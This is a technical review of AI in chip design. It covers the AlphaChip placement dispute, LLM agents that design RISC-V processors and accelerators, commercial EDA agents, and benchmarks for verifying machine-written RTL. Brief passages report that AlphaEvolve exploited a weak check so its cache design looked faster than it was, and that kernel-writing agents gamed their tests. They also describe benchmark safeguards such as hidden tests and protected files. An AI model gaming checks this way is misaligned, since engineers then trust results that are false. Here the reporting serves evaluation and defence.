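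Everyone in this dispute has an interest in the outcome. Cheng and Kahng helped write RePlAce. Markov worked for the EDA company Synopsys and, according to Goldie and colleagues, was an undisclosed co-author of one of the two studies he was assessing. The *Nature* paper's lead authors have since founded a chip-design company. The experiments are therefore a better guide than the accusations, especially the experiments in the San Diego group's update, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025.

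### Pre-training and computing budget

The authors objected mainly that the 2023 re-evaluation trained AlphaChip from scratch, which they compared to testing AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, before it had seen a game of Go. The San Diego group replied that Google's own instructions described training from scratch as giving comparable or better results, and that Google had not yet released a pre-trained version.

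For the update, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues took the version of AlphaChip that Google released in 2024 and fine-tuned it on three circuits, each in three manufacturing technologies. Annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases and a better score in six. AlphaChip had less total negative slack in most cases, although neither method optimises timing directly. Human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of the six cases involving the two larger circuits.

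On a harder test with 532 macros, the pre-trained version succeeded where training from scratch failed, but it took 189 hours. Annealing got a slightly better score in 10 hours. On a smaller circuit, the pre-trained version took about as long to reach a good layout as one trained from scratch. Google had reported that pre-training cut the time from 48 hours to six.

These tests may understate what AlphaChip can do inside Google. The Decoder reported that Google advises users to pre-train on blocks from their own application. The San Diego group tried this with variants of its test circuits and got worse results than with Google's version, but it had no collection of designs comparable to Google's TPU designs. Markov suggests that AlphaChip may be useful for successive revisions of nearly the same design, but that success on near-copies of the training blocks would not show that it can handle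 unfamiliar ones.

Goldie and colleagues also objected that the 2023 tests used half as many GPUs as the *Nature* paper and one-twentieth as many experience-gathering processes, and that they stopped training too early. The update still used eight GPUs, but it increased the processes from 26 to 256 and ran twice the recommended amount of training. It cites an earlier paper by Google researchers for the view that adding even more processes would mainly save time.

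At the cloud prices the San Diego group quotes, an AlphaChip run on one of the larger circuits would cost about $2,100, compared with $36 for annealing. A company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a chip would pay the difference for a better layout, but the extra computing did not reliably produce one.

### Starting positions

Before AlphaChip places anything, Google's software groups the standard cells into clusters. This step used rough positions from a commercial tool, which the *Nature* paper did not mention. In its 2023 tests, the San Diego group found that good starting positions shortened the wires by up to 10 per cent, and Markov argued that AlphaChip had relied on another company's placer.

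Goldie and colleagues replied that AlphaChip itself has no access to these positions. They also criticised the test for placing all the components in one corner, which produced badly unbalanced clusters. When they skipped the step on a TPU block, wirelength barely changed (5,133 without the positions and 5,176 with them). The positions also had little effect in the update, which used newer code and a different technology. The omission made the original work harder to reproduce, but it probably does not explain AlphaChip's results.

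### Annealing and commercial tools

Markov's argument about baselines has held up better. He says the annealing program in Google's comparison lacked two useful kinds of move and probably started from poor layouts. The San Diego group added the missing moves and ran 80 searches in parallel, periodically replacing the weaker ones with copies of the best eight. The table shows the group's results for Ariane, a small processor with 133 macros, on the one test file Google has made public.

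| Method | Wirelength | Score (lower is better) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 0.94 m | 0.761 | 55 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.80 m | 0.750 | 11 hours |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 0.75 m | 0.946 | about 1 minute |
| Human expert | 0.93 m | 1.126 | not given |

Cadence's placer produced the shortest wires but scored much worse than AlphaChip, because congestion and density make up nearly 90 per cent of AlphaChip's score at these weights. With the *Nature* paper's weights of 0.01, the same measurements would put Cadence ahead, with 0.092 against AlphaChip's 0.105. This comparison is unfair to AlphaChip, which had trained with the larger weights, but the ranking clearly depends on the weights.

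Goldie and colleagues consider the comparison with Cadence's placer unfair because the tool is secret, came out later and may have built on their work. The San Diego group then tried versions of the placer from before the *Nature* paper and got similar layouts. Goldie and colleagues also describe a blind comparison from May 2020, in which Google engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial placer 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the remaining blocks tied. The comparison was carefully designed, but Google has not released the layouts, and the team says that standard licences forbid it to publish comparisons with commercial tools.

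Google's continued use of AlphaChip is also evidence in its favour. Goldie and colleagues count 10 AlphaChip layouts in one TPU generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. Markov suggests that Google may have used its own method on unimportant blocks out of loyalty. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd for a multibillion-dollar project and say they spent a long time winning the TPU team's trust. Their answer is partly persuasive, since chip engineers are unlikely to keep adopting layouts that make their product worse. But a layout can be good enough for a TPU without being the best available. Communications of the ACM, the magazine that published Markov's critique, asked Google for benchmark results and did not get them.

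The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether results on public circuits apply to Google's own. On public circuits, AlphaChip has not shown an overall advantage over well-tuned annealing or Cadence's placer. Only Google can properly test AlphaChip on TPU blocks.

### When a good score gives a poor layout

An approximate score is useful only if better scores tend to mean better chips. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tested this by finishing the layout of 30 AlphaChip placements of one circuit. The score's rank correlation was 0.40 with final wirelength, 0.32 with power and only 0.05 with worst slack, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. Across pairs of these placements, the one with the better score had shorter wires about 70 per cent of the time, but better worst slack only about 53 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50 per cent.

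The test included only placements that already scored well, which tends to weaken a correlation. Goldie and colleagues had objected to a similar restriction in the San Diego group's 2023 study. They also pointed out that language models learn useful skills from predicting the next word, a very indirect measure of usefulness. An indirect score can work, but placement programs search hard for small improvements among layouts that are already good, and in that range this score gives little information about timing.

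Other placement programs have the same problem. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, built ChiPBench, a set of 20 circuits for comparing placement programs by the PPA of the finished design. They tested six programs, including annealing and analytical placers and two that use reinforcement learning, but did not test AlphaChip. The open-source OpenROAD tools then completed each layout, adding the network that distributes the clock signal and routing the wires. Programs that led on intermediate measures often produced finished designs with unsatisfactory PPA.

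Wang and colleagues attribute much of this to dataflow (the path data takes through the circuit) and regularity (how neatly the macros line up), which the usual scores don't measure. Scattered macros leave narrow channels between them, and standard cells in those channels need longer wires to reach the rest of the circuit. ChiPBench is limited evidence about macros, because only eight of the 20 circuits in the 2024 preprint contained any. The San Diego results support the same conclusion on larger circuits and with commercial tools.

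### Placement in 2026

Researchers are now trying to account for considerations that AlphaChip's reward formula leaves out, such as power delivery. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* proposes learning the reward from layouts made by experts.

MacroAgent uses a language model to write a placement algorithm instead of training a network to place macros. It deals with legalisation, the step that separates macros that still overlap after a rough placement. Jiang and colleagues divided this step into four parts and gave the model only one, arranging a group of macros in a regular pattern. They chose this part because they could score the result directly. A known method already finds the best answer for another part, and the grouping can be judged only after later steps have run.

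The regularity score is the smallest possible number of channels between the macros divided by the actual number. Nine macros in a three-by-three square need two vertical and two horizontal channels, so a layout with eight channels scores 4/8 = 0.5. The language model received pictures of its results and examples of engineers' solutions, then devised its own algorithms without further help.

Jiang and colleagues tested the finished system with Innovus, Cadence's layout software. Wires were 2.9 per cent shorter than with the legaliser from DREAMPlace, a widely used academic placer, and total negative slack improved by 68.3 per cent. Building MacroAgent into Innovus's own placement process shortened the wires by 1.8 per cent. The wirelength figures are more trustworthy than the slack figure, because in the San Diego tests, rerunning annealing with different random numbers typically changed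 wirelength by about half a per cent and total negative slack by about a third.

DSO.ai and Cerebrus, sold by the EDA companies Synopsys and Cadence, use reinforcement learning to choose settings for layout software. They run the software with those settings and use the results to choose the next ones. Because the layout software produces the score, the search depends less on rough estimates of layout quality, but each trial can take many hours, so the search can run far fewer of them. Goldie and colleagues cite both companies' work among the research that AlphaChip inspired. Most of the published evidence for these products comes from the companies that sell them.

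Most learned placers also cannot change the circuit they are given. Zang and colleagues describe them as specialised solvers that work within a single stage and lack the wider view needed to resolve conflicts between stages. If the RTL connects too many components through one crowded area, a placer can only search for the least bad arrangement, while an engineer could change the circuit.

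## Agents that take a chip from specification to layout

Unlike a placer, an agent that also writes the RTL can change the circuit when the layout turns out to be too slow. Verkor's Design Conductor, the best-documented example so far, works this way from specification to finished layout. Krishna and colleagues ran it in December 2025 and described it in March 2026. They keep its internal design secret but published the full specification and long extracts from the agent's working documents.

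### The specification and the proposal

The 219-word specification was for a RISC-V processor called VerCore. RISC-V is an open instruction set, so anyone may build a processor that uses it. VerCore had to support the basic 32-bit integer instructions (RV32I) and the Zmmul extension, which adds multiplication but not division.

The specification also fixed most of the architecture. It required VerCore to have a five-stage pipeline, in which up to five instructions can be in progress at once, each at a different stage. The stages fetch an instruction, decode it, do the arithmetic, read or write memory, and store the result in a register, one of the processor's small working stores.

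Instructions in a pipeline can interfere with each other. If one needs a result that the previous one has not yet stored, the processor must either pause or pass the result directly between stages, which engineers call forwarding. If an instruction jumps to another part of the program, the processor must discard any instructions it has already fetched from the wrong place.

The specification's targets were a clock rate of 1.6 gigahertz, an average of at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction, and the highest possible score on CoreMark, a standard test program for small processors. Input signals would arrive 70 per cent of the way through each 625-picosecond clock cycle, which left about 190 picoseconds for any logic that depended on them. The agent also received the RISC-V manuals, a compiler and the RISC-V processor simulator Spike.

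Design Conductor first wrote a design proposal that set out what each stage would do and when the processor would forward results, pause or discard instructions. It then reviewed the proposal by working through examples cycle by cycle. For the multiplier, it reviewed seven scenarios, including a multiplication whose result the next instruction needs, and raised two major concerns but no critical ones. The agent revised the proposal throughout the project, even after seeing the timing of a finished layout.

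### Testing and debugging

The agent wrote a testbench for each module and fixed the module until it passed. It then joined the modules and built a larger testbench, which ran programs on the simulated VerCore and checked its registers and memory accesses against Spike's. The programs included MD5, a checksum calculation, and eventually CoreMark.

In one early test, the third value that VerCore stored was wrong. It should have written 0x3224 to register 2 but wrote 0x300c to register 5. The agent traced the fault as follows:

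1. It converted the simulator's recording of 403 signals into a table and wrote Python scripts to search it.
2. It found an instruction at address 0x2008 that jumps to 0x2020, which meant that the processor should have skipped the instruction at 0x200c.
3. It saw that VerCore had recognised the jump correctly but had still carried out the instruction at 0x200c, which it had already fetched.
4. It concluded that the logic for discarding instructions was broken.

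The agent then repaired the logic and ran the test again. This method depends heavily on Spike, which supplied the correct result of every instruction and so let the agent narrow the fault to a few cycles. For a new kind of chip, someone would first have to write a reference like Spike.

### Meeting the timing target

Once the test programs passed, the agent laid out the circuit with the open-source OpenROAD tools, read the timing reports and changed the RTL. It added forwarding to the decode stage and designed a four-stage multiplier, neither of which the specification had asked for. The multiplier could run at 2.57 gigahertz on its own.

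The agent also had to decide how early the processor should resolve a branch, an instruction that jumps only if a condition holds. Resolving it in the decode stage wastes one cycle instead of two, but the comparison lengthens the slowest path through the circuit. Design Conductor wrote both versions, took both to layout and chose the one that wastes one cycle.

Krishna and colleagues stopped the agent after it had used a certain number of tokens. In 12 hours it had produced several versions of VerCore. The best ran at 1.48 gigahertz, 7.5 per cent below the target, and scored 3,261 on CoreMark. They compare this score with that of the Intel Celeron SU2300, an old laptop processor with a clock rate of 1.2 gigahertz.

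### What VerCore lacks

Nobody has manufactured VerCore. Its layout uses ASAP7, an academic process design kit, which describes the transistors, wires and layout rules of a manufacturing process. ASAP7 imitates a typical 7-nanometre process, but no factory runs the process it describes, so the layout can't be manufactured as it is and the clock rate is an estimate.

Results from open kits may not carry over to commercial ones. In *CHIA*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) at Berkeley had an agent speed up BOOM, an open-source processor much more complex than VerCore. The agent worked with an open 130-nanometre kit and raised the clock rate from about 47 to 95 megahertz, for $202 in model fees. The researchers also ran each version through a commercial 16-nanometre process without showing the agent the results. In that process, the agent's first change improved the slowest path by about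 70 per cent, but none of the later changes helped.

VerCore is also only the core of a processor. The specification required connections to caches but not the caches themselves, and the reported area of 2,809 square micrometres excludes them.

The title of Verkor's report calls VerCore "Linux-capable", but the instruction set the agent built does not support that claim. The standard Linux kernel for RISC-V needs atomic instructions, which let several programs share memory safely. It also needs control registers and interrupts to take the processor back from a running program. The specification requires none of these and lists no interrupt input. VerCore could run the test programs, but an engineer would have to extend it considerably before it could run standard Linux.

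### The agent's mistakes

The language models inside Design Conductor sometimes read Verilog as if it were an ordinary program whose lines run one after another. However, a circuit's clock rate depends on the longest chain of gates between two registers. One line that multiplies two 32-bit numbers creates a much longer chain than several lines that each compare two bits. But the agent once reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would shorten the longest chain. Krishna and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the large amount of software in the models' training data. The mistakes used extra time and tokens but did not make the processor incorrect, because the timing reports eventually revealed them.

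The agent also lacked an experienced architect's sense of what would be slow. Its early forwarding circuits were often too long, and it noticed only when it saw the timing results. When one version missed its timing target, the agent began adding pipeline stages, a major change, before looking for a simpler cause.

The wording of the specification mattered too. Without the limit on cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a processor that handled branches and forwarding much worse. When the limit was included, the agent added a cycle counter to its testbench and checked its own work. An engineer has to know to include such a limit, so writing the 219-word specification took a good deal of expertise. Krishna and colleagues expect that experienced architects will have to guide such systems.

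### An accelerator from a research paper

In May 2026, Verkor described Design Conductor 2.0, a version of the agent rebuilt around newer language models, and gave it the less familiar problem of designing an accelerator for attention. A language model keeps numbers in its working memory for every token it has read, and the attention operation uses all of them each time the model produces a new token. The agent designed VerTQ, an accelerator that sits between a processor and its memory, compresses these numbers 4.3-fold with TurboQuant and computes attention on them without decompressing them first. Besides its instructions, the agent received the TurboQuant paper and an existing software version of the method.

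After 80 hours the agent had a design with 5,129 floating-point units and a layout for the chosen FPGA. That FPGA consists of four pieces of silicon, and signals travel slowly from one to another. The agent took this into account from the start, fitted the design onto three of the pieces and kept the crossings between them to a minimum.

VerTQ was harder to check than VerCore because its results did not have to match the reference exactly. The agent used 16-bit numbers where it could, so it had to trace each small difference from the software version to see whether it came from harmless rounding or a bug. Most were reasonable trade-offs between accuracy and hardware resources, but one came from an error in a circuit that computes exponentials, which the agent replaced with a more accurate circuit.

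Krishna and colleagues tested VerTQ in simulation with data from all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, a small language model from China. They had too few servers to simulate more than 64 tokens of text, whereas users often give language models thousands. The agent mapped the circuit to the FPGA, but Verkor does not report running VerTQ on a physical board.

The agent also completed three smaller designs. The table converts Verkor's relative running times into hours.

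| Design | What people supplied | Running time | Token cost (VerCore = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore (first version of the agent) | 219-word specification, Spike | 12 hours | 1 |
| Floating-point adder | A few lines of instructions | about 9 hours | 2.1 |
| Unit that adds up data inside a network switch | An open-source switch and very detailed instructions | about 4 hours | 0.8 |
| AES encryption core | A short request and trusted encryption software | about 48 hours | 4 |
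| VerTQ | The TurboQuant paper, software and instructions | 80 hours | 12 |

The adder is tiny, but the agent wrote 918,000 test cases for it and spent most of its effort on verification. Across the designs, verification and timing used the most tokens, much as they take human teams the most time.

The new version had its own faults. It sometimes aimed for too high a clock rate, or proposed complicated RTL changes when a different tool setting would have solved the problem. It once spent 20 minutes rechecking its work to answer a simple question about the design. Krishna and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now the time people need to review the agent's work.

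### Were the designs in the training data?

Critics of the first version pointed out that many RISC-V processors are public, so the language models may have seen similar designs in training. Krishna and colleagues call this objection "specious", but their own results give it some support. They note that VerCore's slowest path is essentially that of the original MIPS processor and present this as a rediscovery, but MIPS is a standard textbook example, so a model could have reproduced the design from its training data.

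VerTQ is good evidence that the agent does more than copy whole designs. Krishna and colleagues know of no other hardware for TurboQuant, so there was probably nothing to copy. It is weaker evidence that the agent can work without familiar parts, because FlashAttention and floating-point arithmetic are thoroughly documented and the agent had working software to imitate and test against. But engineers also build most new chips from known parts, so an agent that can only do this would still be useful. The encryption core and the adder are little evidence either way, because public versions of both are common.

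### A processor built by agents and tested on an FPGA

*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, October 2026) describes unusually clearly what people and agents each did. At the University of Tokyo, agents turned a very simple RISC-V processor into one that can start three instructions per cycle and works out of order, carrying out each instruction as soon as its inputs are ready.

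A human set the goal for each stage, proposed the main directions (including out-of-order execution), approved the work and decided when to stop. The agents did the detailed design, wrote the RTL, tested it and analysed the results. For part of the project, a GPT model or Claude Opus 5.5 coordinated and reviewed the work, while Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next carried out the tasks.

Itoh and Kadomoto counted the activity behind three of the changes they adopted. The human sent 11 messages, and the coordinating agent issued 18 tasks and 24 reviews. The agents considered 29 versions of the design, simulated 27, laid out six for the FPGA and measured two on a physical board.

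| Design | CoreMark score per megahertz | Clock rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, one instruction at a time | 1.36 | 25 MHz |
| Five-stage pipeline | 2.87 | 100 MHz |
| Two instructions per cycle, in order | 3.32 | 100 MHz |
| Three per cycle, out of order | 5.44 | 100 MHz |
| Final version | 5.61 | 130 MHz |
| NaxRiscv, an existing open-source processor | 5.02 | 155 MHz |

The final version scores 12 per cent more per megahertz than NaxRiscv. But NaxRiscv has a higher clock rate, so its total score is slightly better (about 778 against 731), and it uses fewer than half as many of the FPGA's logic cells. NaxRiscv's developers used a faster grade of FPGA, however, so comparing the totals is unfair. VerCore scored 2.2 per megahertz, less than the Tokyo group's five-stage version, although compiler settings also affect these scores.

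Using an FPGA board let the agents run much longer tests. A full CoreMark run took 3.9 hours in simulation but 24.5 minutes on the FPGA, including the time to lay out the circuit. Once the layout existed, a repeat run took about half a minute.

The longer tests revealed a slowdown that a short one had missed. The agents had changed how the processor predicts branches, and the new version needed fewer cycles in a test of 10 CoreMark rounds but 10 per cent more over 8,000 rounds. The agent responsible rejected the change after two runs on the board, and a full simulation confirmed the result more than three hours later.

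The coordinating agent then asked another agent to find the cause. An out-of-order processor may read from memory before an earlier write to the same address has finished, and then has to repeat the read. A predictor records which reads have failed and makes them wait next time. At round 238, the predictor stored a setting that made one read wait for so many earlier writes that the read could never fail again. The predictor changed its settings only after a failure, so it never corrected this one, and the processor stayed slow. The coordinating agent chose a fix that needed no extra memory in the circuit.

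### Working on larger designs

VerCore and the Tokyo processor are both small. *LLMs in Digital EDA* (Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis, 2026) examined 46 published systems and found that their performance fell sharply as designs grew. It cites one report of complete failure above about 3,500 lines of code. A language model can read only a limited amount at once, so an agent must repeatedly reconstruct what it knew about the rest of the design, and it loses information in the process.

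Verkor says, without giving measurements, that Design Conductor has no particular trouble with millions of lines and that it repaired faults in a processor with 13 pipeline stages. The Berkeley group's results are better evidence. Cui and colleagues gave an agent the descriptions of three sets of extra RISC-V instructions and asked it to add them to BOOM, an out-of-order processor that runs Linux. A separate program ran the tests and returned a record of each failure. The agent never saw the test system, so it could not change the tests to make its work pass.

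All three extensions worked. One adds instructions for manipulating individual bits. With it, BOOM correctly completed a standard set of 12 programs, totalling more than 25 trillion instructions, and ran them 5.6 per cent faster on average. Most of that gain came from one program, which ran 66 per cent faster; the other 11 ran only about 1.4 per cent faster on average. Extra instructions for cryptography made some encryption tests about ten times as fast.

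The model fees were $24 for the bit instructions, $46 for cryptography and $5 for the simplest extension. Testing needed far more computing, and the group used a cluster of 28 machines with 1,024 processor cores for the two larger extensions. These tasks are narrower than designing a processor, because people had already written BOOM and described every new instruction, but they show that agents can now change a large existing design without breaking it.

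### How much of the architecture agents choose

In the best-documented projects, people still make most decisions about a chip's architecture. Verkor's specification prescribed VerCore's five stages, and the person in Tokyo proposed out-of-order execution.

Agents make more of the smaller choices, though reports can exaggerate how much they decide. Krishna and colleagues write that Design Conductor 2.0 chose very different structures for its encryption core on an FPGA and on a 7-nanometre chip. The FPGA version looks up values in small tables, while the 7-nanometre version splits the same calculation into many short steps. But the user had already told the agent that the tables would be too slow on the 7-nanometre chip and that it would have to divide the calculation into steps. VerTQ is a better example of an agent making its own choices, because its instructions included only some "current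 thinking" about where the accelerator should sit and left the agent to work out the internal structure.

Automated search can also look for new architectural ideas. The ArchAgent project used AlphaEvolve to design rules for replacing data in a processor's cache, and its rules beat the best human ones under the conditions of an earlier design competition. Cui and colleagues note that the simulator usually used for this work does not estimate power, area or signal delays, so a winning rule may be impractical to build. They add that the simulator is slow, and can take days to simulate a billion instructions on a four-core processor. In an early experiment, AlphaEvolve exploited a badly enforced check to discard memory traffic, which made its design look faster than it was.

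OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had improved the designs of RISC-V cores. The company now also tests its models on designing a core from a specification.

### Commercial design agents

The main EDA companies began selling their own agents in 2026. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026), published by the news site Tom's Hardware, reports that Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens all offer them but define "autonomous" differently. The agents still depend on the companies' older tools. An agent may decide what to change, but the conventional software calculates whether the signals arrive on time.

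| Product | Status in autumn 2026 | Vendor's own figures |
|---|---|---|
| Synopsys AgentEngineer | General release planned by the end of 2026 | Verification finished up to 50 times faster, 20% higher test coverage, 30% higher productivity |
| GPT-Synopsys (OpenAI and Synopsys) | In development, with early trials at chip companies | None |
| Cadence Maestro | Early access for selected customers | Up to 30% better results and up to 5 times the work per token |

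AgentEngineer is a set of seven agents for tasks such as verification, layout and analogue design (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). They run on the Autopilot platform, which stores what they learn about a project and controls which data they may use. Customers can connect other companies' models and agents to Autopilot.

The AgentEngineer figures come from a press release, Design & Reuse's *Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents*, which attributes them to "market leaders" and gives them as best cases. A 50-fold speed-up in one step is compatible with a 30 per cent gain in productivity, because the other steps are no faster (Amdahl's law). The 30 per cent figure is probably the better guide to what a whole team would notice.

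Synopsys and OpenAI announced GPT-Synopsys on 30 September (Synopsys, 2026). General-purpose models can already run EDA tools, but the companies want a model that uses them as an expert would. According to the press release, *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys* (Design & Reuse), engineers will give the model a goal, such as lower power, and its agents will run the tools and revise the design until it is ready for an engineer to review. The companies will share the revenue.

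In October, Cadence announced Maestro, a family of models it has trained further for chip design with reinforcement learning. As with Cerebrus, the reward depends on calculations by Cadence's own design tools. Design & Reuse's *Cadence Introduces Maestro, a Domain-Specialized AI Model Portfolio*, another press release, compares Maestro with an unnamed general-purpose model. It also quotes Socionext, a Japanese chip company that is only now putting one of Cadence's agents into use and expects it to raise productivity up to fivefold.

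### Why design data is scarce

Youngman and colleagues report that hardware code makes up less than 0.1 per cent of public code, largely because companies keep their designs secret. CUDA was about as rare in training data, yet models have learned to write working kernels, so the shortage of hardware code may not limit them for long.

Records of how designs turned out are harder to replace. To learn which RTL makes a fast, small circuit, a model needs examples of code paired with the resulting timing reports, power estimates and layouts. It needs many examples because small changes in the code can have large, unpredictable effects on the layout, yet each layout can take hours to produce. Youngman and colleagues argue that models therefore fall into a "syntax trap", learning to write plausible code without learning what kind of physical circuit it will produce. They cite a comparison in which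 working designs from language models took up 11 to 38 per cent more area than human-optimised ones.

Manufacturers' process kits are also confidential. Cui and colleagues could not give their agent data from the 16-nanometre process, because the agent's public model would have sent it to an outside company. The agent had to optimise for the open 130-nanometre kit instead. They suggest either removing confidential details from the results before giving them to a model or running smaller models on a company's own machines.

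Downing (2026) reports in *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models* that customers can run Cadence's Maestro on their own premises and train it further on their own designs. This favours large chip companies, which have years of past projects to train on. GPT-Synopsys will run on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI and Synopsys say they will not train it on customers' data. Neither arrangement would give one model access to the whole industry's designs.

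EDA companies can produce some of the missing data by running their tools on designs they are free to use. OpenAI should be able to do the same, because it is licensing Synopsys's tools to develop GPT-Synopsys. Youngman and colleagues warn that this kind of reinforcement learning has worked well on selected benchmarks but has not generalised well, because its rewards depend on a fixed set of reference designs.

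## Testing whether a machine-written chip design is correct

A chip company cannot rewire a chip after manufacture, whereas a software company can fix a bug by sending users a new version. Engineers can sometimes work around a fault, for example by changing the compiler so that programs avoid a faulty instruction, though this usually makes the chip slower. Otherwise the company has to correct the design and manufacture the chip again, which is called a re-spin, and the new masks alone can cost tens of millions of dollars.

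The cost is higher still if customers find the bug. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions, because five entries were missing from a table in the division circuit. Intel estimated that about one in nine billion random divisions would trigger the fault, but it still had to offer replacements and took a $475 million charge.

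### Simulation and formal proof

Engineers can rarely simulate a circuit on every possible input. There are about 1.8 × 10^19 pairs of 32-bit numbers, so testing an adder on all of them at a million pairs per second would take about 585,000 years. Engineers therefore test a mix of random inputs and cases they expect to cause trouble. They also measure coverage, the share of the design that the tests have exercised. Tests with high coverage can still miss faults, because a test can run a faulty line without producing a wrong result.

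Simulation already uses an enormous amount of computing. Electronic Specifier's *Industry’s first fully autonomous AI chip design engineer* (2026) reports that Nvidia uses billions of computing hours a year for millions of tests. The figure comes from coverage of the launch of a Cadence verification agent, so it is only a rough guide.

Formal verification software treats the inputs as unknowns and searches for any combination that violates a property, such as "the cache never stores the same result twice". If it finds one, it returns a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that leads to the fault. If it proves that none exists, the property holds even in cases that nobody thought of testing. A common way to prove this is induction, in which the software shows that the property holds after a reset and that, if it holds in one clock cycle, it holds in the next.

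Proofs get harder as circuits store more bits, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible states. A circuit with 300 bits of storage has more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. The software can reason about many states at once, but for large designs engineers often settle for a bounded proof, which covers a limited number of clock cycles.

| Method | What a pass shows | When a fault can remain |
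|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The design gave the expected results in the cases that engineers ran | It appears only in other cases |
| Bounded proof | The property holds for all allowed inputs over a fixed number of cycles | It takes longer to appear |
| Full proof | The property always holds, under the stated assumptions | The property is incomplete or an assumption is false |
| Equivalence check | Two versions of a circuit, such as its RTL and its netlist, behave the same | Both versions contain it |

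### How AIChipBench works

*AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether agents write correct RTL. Four agents made 9,136 attempts to build accelerators for small language models. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

Each accelerator runs a decoder, the kind of language model that produces text one token at a time. At each step, the circuit reads a token, computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and updates stored values that later steps will need. In simplified form, one step is

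(scores, next state) = F(token, position, current state, weights)

where the state is everything the circuit has stored about the text so far. An error in the state can leave the current scores correct and spoil later ones.

Wang and colleagues checked the designs against an integer reference, a program that specifies every detail of the arithmetic, including the number of bits, the order of additions and the rounding. Any difference from the reference is therefore an error, whereas some of VerTQ's differences from its software version were harmless rounding. The reference also gives the correct stored values at each transaction, when one part of the circuit accepts data from another. Agents could query the reference but not read its code.

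In one task, the agent adapted a working accelerator to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a 24-layer model. It was limited to 12 hours, 420 tool calls and 260,000 output tokens. A complete round of testing and synthesis took 162 minutes on the reference design, so the agent had time for at most four rounds. In other tasks, the agent received only the modules' interfaces and some supporting parts, and had to write the decoder itself. The accepted designs for full-size decoders contained thousands of lines of new RTL, far more than the 3,500 lines at which an earlier study had reported complete failure.

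When an agent submitted its design, the evaluator froze the RTL and tested a clean copy. It accepted the design only if all of the following held:

- The agent had not altered any protected files.
- The design passed all the public tests, including checks of stored values that the agent might not have seen.
- It passed hidden tests with new weights and text, resets in the middle of use and delays in the memory's responses.
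- It could go through synthesis.
- On all but the two smallest tasks, it passed bounded checks on a scaled-down version of the controller.

The agent never saw the results of the hidden tests, so it could not adjust its design to pass them. This precaution mattered because kernel-writing agents had found several ways to game their tests. An attempt counted as a failure if it ran out of time, tool calls or tokens before submission.

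### A value stored twice

Modules on a chip pass data with a handshake. The sender signals that its result is valid, the receiver signals that it is ready, and the transfer happens only in a clock cycle when both signals are on. Suppose a cache stores a result in every cycle when it is valid, without checking whether the next module is ready. If that module is busy for one cycle, the cache stores the same result in that cycle and again in the next.

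A simplified example shows why nobody may notice an error. The attention operation takes a weighted average of stored values. Suppose all the weights are equal and the cache stores the first value twice.

| Step | New value | Correct cache | Correct average | Faulty cache | Faulty average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10, 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 10, 4 | 7 | 10, 10, 4 | 8 |

After step 1 the cache is wrong, but the average is exactly right. After step 2 the average is wrong too, but the model will choose a different token only if the error changes which token scores highest.

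Wang and colleagues built a small decoder with this fault. The stored values first went wrong at transaction 2, the scores at transaction 5 and the chosen token at transaction 6, so a test that compared only the first five tokens would have missed the fault. An incomplete repair that protected only the data in the cache made all the outputs correct, but the checks on stored values still failed.

GPT-5.6 Sol then repaired the decoder twice, with different information each time. When the test reported stored values, the agent learned that the cache had 4 valid entries at transaction 2, when it should have had only 2 entries. When the test reported only outputs, the agent learned that the scores at transaction 5 were 12, 12, −6 and −5 instead of 13, 12, −6 and −6. Both times it found the same one-line repair, which made the cache store an entry only after the next module had accepted the result.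 In a decoder with thousands of lines, however, the outputs alone might be less helpful, because a score that is off by one could have many causes, whereas an incorrect entry count points to the cache.

### Feedback that locates the fault

To measure how much this information matters, Wang and colleagues ran three of the tasks with three levels of feedback. Each agent attempted the same 96 problems at each level.

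| What a failed test told the agent | Accepted designs | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Which outputs were wrong | 144 of 384 | 37.5% |
| Also that some stored value was wrong | 208 of 384 | 54.2% |
| Also which stored value went wrong first | 295 of 384 | 76.8% |

Feedback that located the first wrong value raised the acceptance rate by 25.0 to 46.9 percentage points over output-only feedback, depending on the agent and task. It also cut the agent-hours per accepted design from 13.4 to 6.5, counting failed attempts.

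Telling agents where the error first appeared helped mainly with repairs. Agents told only that a stored value was wrong found the fault in 142 of the 169 attempts that contained one, but repaired it in 87. Agents told the location found the fault in 151 of 166 attempts and repaired it in 123.

Giving a model more information about a faulty design does not always help it find the fault. *ChipBench* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the placement benchmark ChiPBench, tested models on debugging faulty designs with and without recordings of the circuit's signals over time. As Wang and colleagues note, the recordings improved the results of 8 models but worsened those of 13. A recording contains the evidence needed to find a fault, but the model has to search for it, whereas a message about the first wrong value gives the model that evidence directly.

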